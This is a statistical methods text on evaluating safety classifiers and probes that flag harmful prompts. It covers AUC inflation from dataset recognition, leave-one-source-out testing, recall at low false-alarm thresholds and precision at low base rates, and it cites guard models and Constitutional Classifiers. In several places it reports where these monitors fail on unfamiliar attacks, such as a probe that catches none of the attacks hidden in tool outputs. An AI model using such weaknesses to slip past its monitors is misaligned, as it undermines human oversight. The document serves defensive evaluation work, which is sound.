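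A detector that only recognizes which dataset a prompt came from can still have a high AUC. For example, dataset A has 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and dataset B has the reverse. The detector gives every prompt from A a score of 1 and every prompt from B a score of 0. In 81% of the pairs, the harmful prompt comes from A and the harmless one from B, so the detector ranks them correctly. In another 18%, both come from the same dataset and tie, which counts as half. The overall AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the AUC within each dataset is 0.5. If A were entirely harmful and B entirely harmless, the overall AUC would be 1.0, and we couldn't detect the problem by computing the AUC within each dataset because neither would contain both classes.

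Michael and Tian formalize this difference. Their population AUC compares positives and negatives from the whole population, while their personalized AUC averages the AUC within clusters, such as patients or datasets. They show that the population AUC can approach 1 while the personalized AUC stays near 0.5, when the numbers of positives and negatives in a cluster are related to its scores. Balancing the datasets limits this gap. If every cluster has the same number of positives and the same number of negatives, the population AUC cannot exceed 0.875 when the personalized AUC is 0.5.

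Dataset recognition probably doesn't fully explain the drop to 0.912. Fomin also found a 12.5-point gap in accuracy on five datasets that contain both classes in reasonable proportions. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise did not close it either. Some held-out datasets may contain attacks unlike anything in the training data. Whatever the cause, a team that deploys the probe on new traffic faces the same problem of lower performance on unfamiliar data.

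### Comparing scores from different folds

Part of the drop may come from pooling. The AUC of 0.912 was computed from the pooled scores of 17 detectors, and pooling can lower an AUC, as explained in the section on cross-validation. Holding out whole datasets makes this more likely, because removing an entirely malicious dataset changes both the mix of classes and the kinds of attack in the training data. Fomin gave the classes equal total weight during training, which should reduce the effect but not remove differences in scale between the detectors.

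Pooling is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A related probe, which used a sparse re-encoding of the activations, had an average AUC of 0.867 within the held-out mixed datasets, and each of those AUCs came from a single detector.

David and Fomin returned to this problem in *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026). They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the input, and took the probe's score at the end of that instruction. They tested three language models on 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts, always holding out whole datasets. To get an AUC even for datasets with no harmless prompts, they compared each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless ones.

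An instruction that named the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. The meaningless labels A and B did about as well, so the gain seems to come simply from asking for a classification. Asking the model only to read the message carefully changed Llama's average AUC little, but raised its AUC by about 9 points on one dataset and lowered it by 19 on another.

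David and Fomin warn that the AUCs themselves are less trustworthy than the differences between instructions, because each fold's detector may have its own offset. A detector that scores everything slightly higher raises the AUC of its held-out dataset, because detectors from other folds scored the shared harmless pool. If the offset is similar with and without the instruction, subtracting one AUC from the other removes most of its effect. An instruction that changes the offset would still distort the comparison.

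The instruction raised the AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and David and Fomin apply a sign test to that count. But these results are also related, because all three models were tested on the same nine datasets. Averaging over the models leaves nine differences, all of them positive. If gains and losses were equally likely, all nine would have the same sign by chance in 1 of 256 cases. The averages still support the conclusion that the instruction raises the AUC, but they provide much less evidence than 27 independent results would.

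### Why no .632+ correction can find the gap

The .632+ estimate corrects for testing a detector on its own training items, but not for testing it on new items from the same sources. In the notation of the first section, it estimates $\Psi(P_n,P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the population that produced the sample. A team deploying the detector needs $\Psi(P_n,P_1)$, where $P_1$ is the traffic the detector will face, and no resample of $P_n$ contains items that only $P_1$ produces.

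In Fomin's data, the smallest of the 17 datasets has 400 items. The probability that an ordinary bootstrap sample leaves out all 400 is about $e^{-400}$, so in practice every refitted probe trains on every source. If the probe's apparent AUC is 1.0 and its out-of-bag AUC is 0.996, the .632+ estimate is 0.9975. The correction raises the out-of-bag AUC by 0.0015, but the AUC on unfamiliar datasets drops by 0.084.

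A locked test set does not help if it comes from the same sources, as the AUC of 0.997 on separate test items shows. Using a finished guard model does not help either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91% of prompts correctly on public benchmarks but only 34% of new ones. These are accuracies at one threshold, so they don't show how much of the drop came from worse ranking. Changing the template around the prompts moved the model's overall accuracy by only one percentage point, so a test that varied only the templates would not have revealed the drop.

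### Leaving out one source at a time

A team with several sources can estimate its own gap:

1. Group the items by how they were collected. Merge datasets that share seed requests, templates or authors, and remove duplicates across the groups.
2. Hold out one source and run the entire building procedure on the rest. Any search over settings should hold out further sources in its inner loop.
3. If the held-out source contains both classes, compute the AUC within it.
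4. If it contains only positives, also hold out a source of negatives and score both with the same detector.
5. Repeat for every source and report each AUC, with the number of positives behind it.
6. Train the final detector on all the sources.

Step 4 avoids comparing scores across folds. Pairing the six malicious datasets in Fomin's collection with the five harmless ones would take 30 fits, and the mixed datasets would take six more. The AUC for a pair can still reflect a difference in style between the two sources, but the detector has not had the chance to learn either style. Harmless prompts from the team's own traffic make the best comparison, because those are the prompts the detector must separate from attacks.

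Fomin's audit shows why step 1 includes a search for duplicates. About 10.5% of the items, all of them harmless, had exact copies in other datasets. Holding out a dataset does not make its items new to the classifier if another dataset contains them. Similar sources cause a milder version of this problem. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of separately, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

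Results from only a few sources are hard to generalise. Suppose a team has three sources and gets AUCs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.76. The mean is 0.87, but a 95% interval for the mean over all such sources, using the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, runs from 0.63 to above 1. Labelling more prompts from the same three sources would make each AUC more precise but would barely narrow that interval. Each detector also trains on only two sources, so it may do worse on a new source than the final detector, which trains on all three.

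Even 17 sources are not a random sample of future traffic. Fomin notes that the procedure understates the deployment gap when the datasets share a methodology, and can err in either direction when they do not represent real traffic. The results also do not carry over between language models. When one dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of those attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

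A team whose harmful prompts all come from one source cannot use this procedure. It needs harmful prompts from other sources to estimate how well the classifier handles unfamiliar ones. A few dozen prompts from several new sources would be more informative for this than hundreds from the source it already has.

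## From AUC to the threshold a filter uses

A deployed filter acts on everything that scores above a single threshold. Developers usually set that threshold high so that the filter flags very few harmless prompts. AUC averages over all thresholds, so even a reliable AUC estimate doesn't determine how many harmful prompts the filter will catch at the threshold in use.

### Recall at a low false-alarm rate

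Recall is another name for the true-positive rate (the share of positives flagged), and the false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate (the share of negatives flagged). If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions of equal spread, the AUC $A$ determines the recall at any false-alarm rate $\alpha$:

$$\text{recall}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)$$

| AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
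|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

When the spreads are unequal, the same AUC can correspond to very different recall. At an AUC of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, recall is 62% if the positives' scores are twice as spread out as the negatives', and 0.6% if they are half as spread out. Without any assumption about the distributions, AUC tells us almost nothing about recall at such a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 99% score below every harmful prompt. The AUC is 0.99, but a filter limited to 0.1% false alarms catches no harmful prompts. If instead 1% of harmful prompts score below every harmless prompt and the rest score above every harmless prompt, the AUC is still 0.99, but the filter catches 99% of harmful prompts.

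Real classifiers also depart from the equal-spread curve. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested four published safety classifiers on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. The last column gives the recall that the formula above predicts from each AUC.

| Classifier | AUC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
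| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% | 89% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% | 55% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% |

Recall at a low false-alarm rate can also drop sharply while the AUC stays fairly high. Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe to the base version of a Gemma model and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. The AUC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a probe fitted directly to the second version, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1%.

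Accuracy can hide the same problem. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts, averaged over nine tests, with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 13.8%. Without the reasoning step, it was less accurate overall but caught 40.0% at the 1% rate. Reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so harmless texts that the classifier misjudged scored as high as the harmful ones, and no threshold could separate them.

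### Precision when harmful prompts are rare

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, it depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of traffic that is harmful:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\times\text{recall}}{\pi\times\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\times\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a filter has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. In a million prompts, the filter flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of 1,090 flags, or 8%, are correct. On a test set with equal classes, the same filter would have a precision of 99.9%.

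For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, about one harmless prompt in 11,000. Having only 8% of flags correct is poor for a filter that bans accounts, but it may be fine for one that sends flagged prompts to a classifier that uses more compute. In the two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the first classifier passes about 10% of all traffic to the second, so nearly all of its flags are false alarms by design.

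### How many positives and negatives the limits need

For a fixed detector and a threshold chosen in advance, recall is a proportion and has exact binomial limits. The lower limit is the recall at which the filter would have a 2.5% probability of catching at least as many positives as it did, and the upper limit is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% probability of catching at most that many. If the filter catches 20 out of 20, the lower limit is 83%, the same as for a perfect AUC from 20 positives.

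| Positives caught | Recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

These intervals have at least 95% coverage if the prompts are unrelated.

The false-alarm rate needs negatives, and many of them. If a filter flags none of $n$ harmless prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 harmless prompts without a single false alarm, or about 4,700 with one. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval requires 3,688 without an error.)

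Even a good filter can fail this test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 harmless prompts without a false alarm. To give that filter an 80% chance of demonstrating a rate below 0.1%, the team would need about 19,000 harmless prompts and could allow 12 false alarms. Extra negatives are therefore essential at a strict threshold, even though going from 100 to 1,000 hardly improved the precision of the AUC with 20 positives.

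The negatives also have to resemble the traffic the filter will see. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The published rates for those conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably contains 61 of them. If so, the probe flagged seven, which gives an exact interval from 5% to 22%.

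### Thresholds chosen on the test items

Many papers find the threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms on the harmless test prompts and report the recall there. The false-alarm rate on those prompts is then 1% by construction, but the rate on new prompts may be quite different. Llorente-Saguer's threshold lies between the seventh and eighth highest of 750 harmless scores. Over repeated samples, the true false-alarm rate of such a threshold would range from about 0.5% to 1.9%. The Aegis test set, one of the nine that Chegini and colleagues used, has only about 126 harmless prompts. A 1% limit therefore allows one false alarm, and the true rate could be from 0.2% to 4.4%.

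*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) calls recall computed this way a "retrospective diagnostic". The term is fair because this recall is a point on the test set's ROC curve, at a threshold a team could not have set before seeing the labels.

Choosing the threshold by looking at the positives makes the recall measured on them too optimistic. If a team puts the threshold just below the lowest-scoring of its 20 positives, the observed recall is 100%, but the average recall on new positives is 20/21, or about 95%.

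The simplest remedy is a separate calibration set. *AERIC* chooses its threshold on held-out data, where it allows at most 10% false alarms, and then applies it to other benchmarks. Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of traffic for setting the threshold and for testing. When no separate data exist, setting the threshold becomes one more choice to repeat inside the resampling loop:

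1. Hold out one positive and a tenth of the negatives.
2. Cross-validate the building procedure on the remaining items, and set the threshold that flags the chosen share of the negatives' held-out scores.
3. Refit the detector on all the remaining items and apply that threshold to the items from step 1.
4. Repeat for every combination of one positive and one tenth of the negatives, and report the average share of positives and of negatives flagged.

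Step 2 needs the detector's scores on items it was not trained on. A probe that separates its training data gives the training negatives unusually low scores, so a threshold set from those scores would be too low, and the false-alarm rate on new prompts would be far above the target.

This procedure avoids one difficulty of pooled AUCs. Detectors from different rounds may score on different scales, but each has its own threshold, so their yes-or-no decisions can be combined. The procedure still needs enough negatives to set each threshold. With 900 negatives in each round, a 1% threshold depends on the nine highest-scoring ones, and a 0.1% threshold would depend on less than one.

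### Partial AUC, average precision and .632+

Two other measures give more weight to the top of the ranking without depending on a single threshold. Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average recall over the range. If the range is 0 to 10%, false-alarm rates below 1% get only a tenth of the weight. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that puts the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, so rates below 1% get half the weight in a range from 0.1% to 10%.

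Average precision summarises the curve of precision against recall. It is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn. In the seven-item example from the first section, the three precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so their mean is 0.76. If the test set contained ten copies of each negative, the AUC would still be 0.79, but the average precision would fall to 0.43.

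Average precision is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. On harmful advice, *AERIC* reports an average precision of 0.77 for ShieldGemma, even though ShieldGemma's AUC of 0.37 is worse than guessing. Positives probably make up more than three quarters of that test set, which would explain the high average precision.

The .632+ formula can be written for any of these measures by replacing 0.5 with the value that a useless detector would get. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026), which measures how well an attacker can identify a model's training images, gives this value as 0.5 for AUC and 1% for recall at 1% false alarms. The others follow from the definitions:

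| Measure | Value for a useless detector |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 0.01 |
| Average recall from 0 to 10% false alarms | 0.05 |
| Average recall from 0.1% to 10%, logarithmic scale | 0.021 |
| Average precision, 20 positives and 1,000 negatives | 0.026 |

(The last value is slightly above the base rate of 0.020 because a positive sometimes lands near the top by luck. It rises to about 0.033 for the 7 positives and 368 negatives that a typical bootstrap sample leaves out.)

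Suppose a probe has an apparent recall of 1.0 at 1% false alarms and an out-of-bag recall of 0.50. The no-information recall is 0.01, so the relative overfitting rate is 0.50 / 0.99 = 0.505. The weight on the out-of-bag recall is then 0.776, and the .632+ estimate is 0.61. Code that kept 0.5, the no-information value for AUC, would get an overfitting rate of 1 and an estimate of 0.50.

The result of 0.61 is at least consistent with the AUC version. On the equal-spread curve, a recall of 0.50 at 1% corresponds to an AUC of 0.95. The .632+ formula raises that AUC to 0.967, which corresponds to a recall of 0.61. Recall also suits Efron's distance argument better than AUC does, because it is an average over single items. But the increase of 11 percentage points depends on an assumed learning curve. The .632+ simulations in earlier sections measured error rates, AUC and Brier scores, so they don't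 directly show whether the correction is the right size for recall, partial AUC or average precision. Until someone tests this, the recall from the four-step procedure is the safer number to report.

### What developers publish

Papers increasingly report recall at a low false-alarm rate alongside AUC. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives AUC, average precision and recall at 1%, 5% and 10% false alarms, because harmless prompts dominate real traffic. He et al. report AUC, its logarithmic variant and recall at 1% false alarms. Their new probe raised AUC by less than 0.01 over a baseline of 0.974, closing 31% of the gap to 1, and improved that recall by 36%. Llorente-Saguer recommends always reporting at least one such measure and describing the harmless prompts used to compute it.

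Developers of deployed filters often leave AUC out of their main results. Kramár and colleagues, for example, report false-alarm and miss rates on nine kinds of data, at a threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors. In that sum, one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set the thresholds for its first system of filters. Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as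 not statistically significant.

In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the later system's thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and report that the final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries over a month. A sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three such flags, so measuring a rate this low requires far more traffic.

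A flag rate is easy to measure because you don't need labels. It also puts an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, since a filter that flags 0.05% of mostly harmless traffic can't have a false-alarm rate much above 0.05%. It gives no information about recall, which still has to be measured with labelled attacks or by having people try to break the system.

### When AUC is the better measure

AUC uses every positive-negative pair and doesn't require a threshold. This makes it useful early in development, before the team has decided whether the detector will block prompts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate or pass 10% of traffic to a second check.

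AUC is also less noisy than recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. With 20 positives and equal-spread normal scores, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02, while the corresponding recall of 50% at 1% false alarms has a standard error of at least 0.11. But this overstates AUC's advantage, because detectors also differ more in recall. Suppose the team compares this detector with one whose AUC is 0.90, using 1,000 negatives and treating the two estimates as independent. The true difference is 0.05 in AUC and 20 percentage points in recall at 1% false alarms, and each difference is about 1.2 standard errors.

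With 100 harmless prompts, the threshold depends on just one of them. The difference in recall shrinks to about 0.7 standard errors, while the difference in AUC stays above 1.1. The result is similar at 0.1% false alarms with 1,000 harmless prompts. So AUC is steadier mainly because it doesn't depend on a threshold estimated from a few extreme scores.

In David and Fomin's tests of classification instructions, AUC did not always track recall at 1% false alarms. For Llama, the instruction with the real class names and the one with the labels A and B had almost the same average AUC (0.936 and 0.934), but recall was 28 percentage points higher with the real names. On HarmBench, adding the instruction with the labels A and B raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.90 but lowered recall from 24% to 4.5%.

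A team that looked only at AUC would have treated the two instructions as interchangeable. But David and Fomin describe recall at 1% as a "high-variance operating point" and trust only the direction of the difference, which was the same on all nine datasets. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine datasets used the same pool of harmless prompts. If a few of those prompts scored unusually high with the labels A and B, recall would fall on every dataset. David and Fomin advise comparing prompted detectors on a measure that needs no threshold.

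A team with 20 positives can reasonably use AUC to narrow down the candidate detectors, provided their ROC curves don't cross near the false-alarm rate the filter will use. To decide whether the chosen detector is good enough to deploy, the team needs its recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter will use, with exact confidence limits for both.
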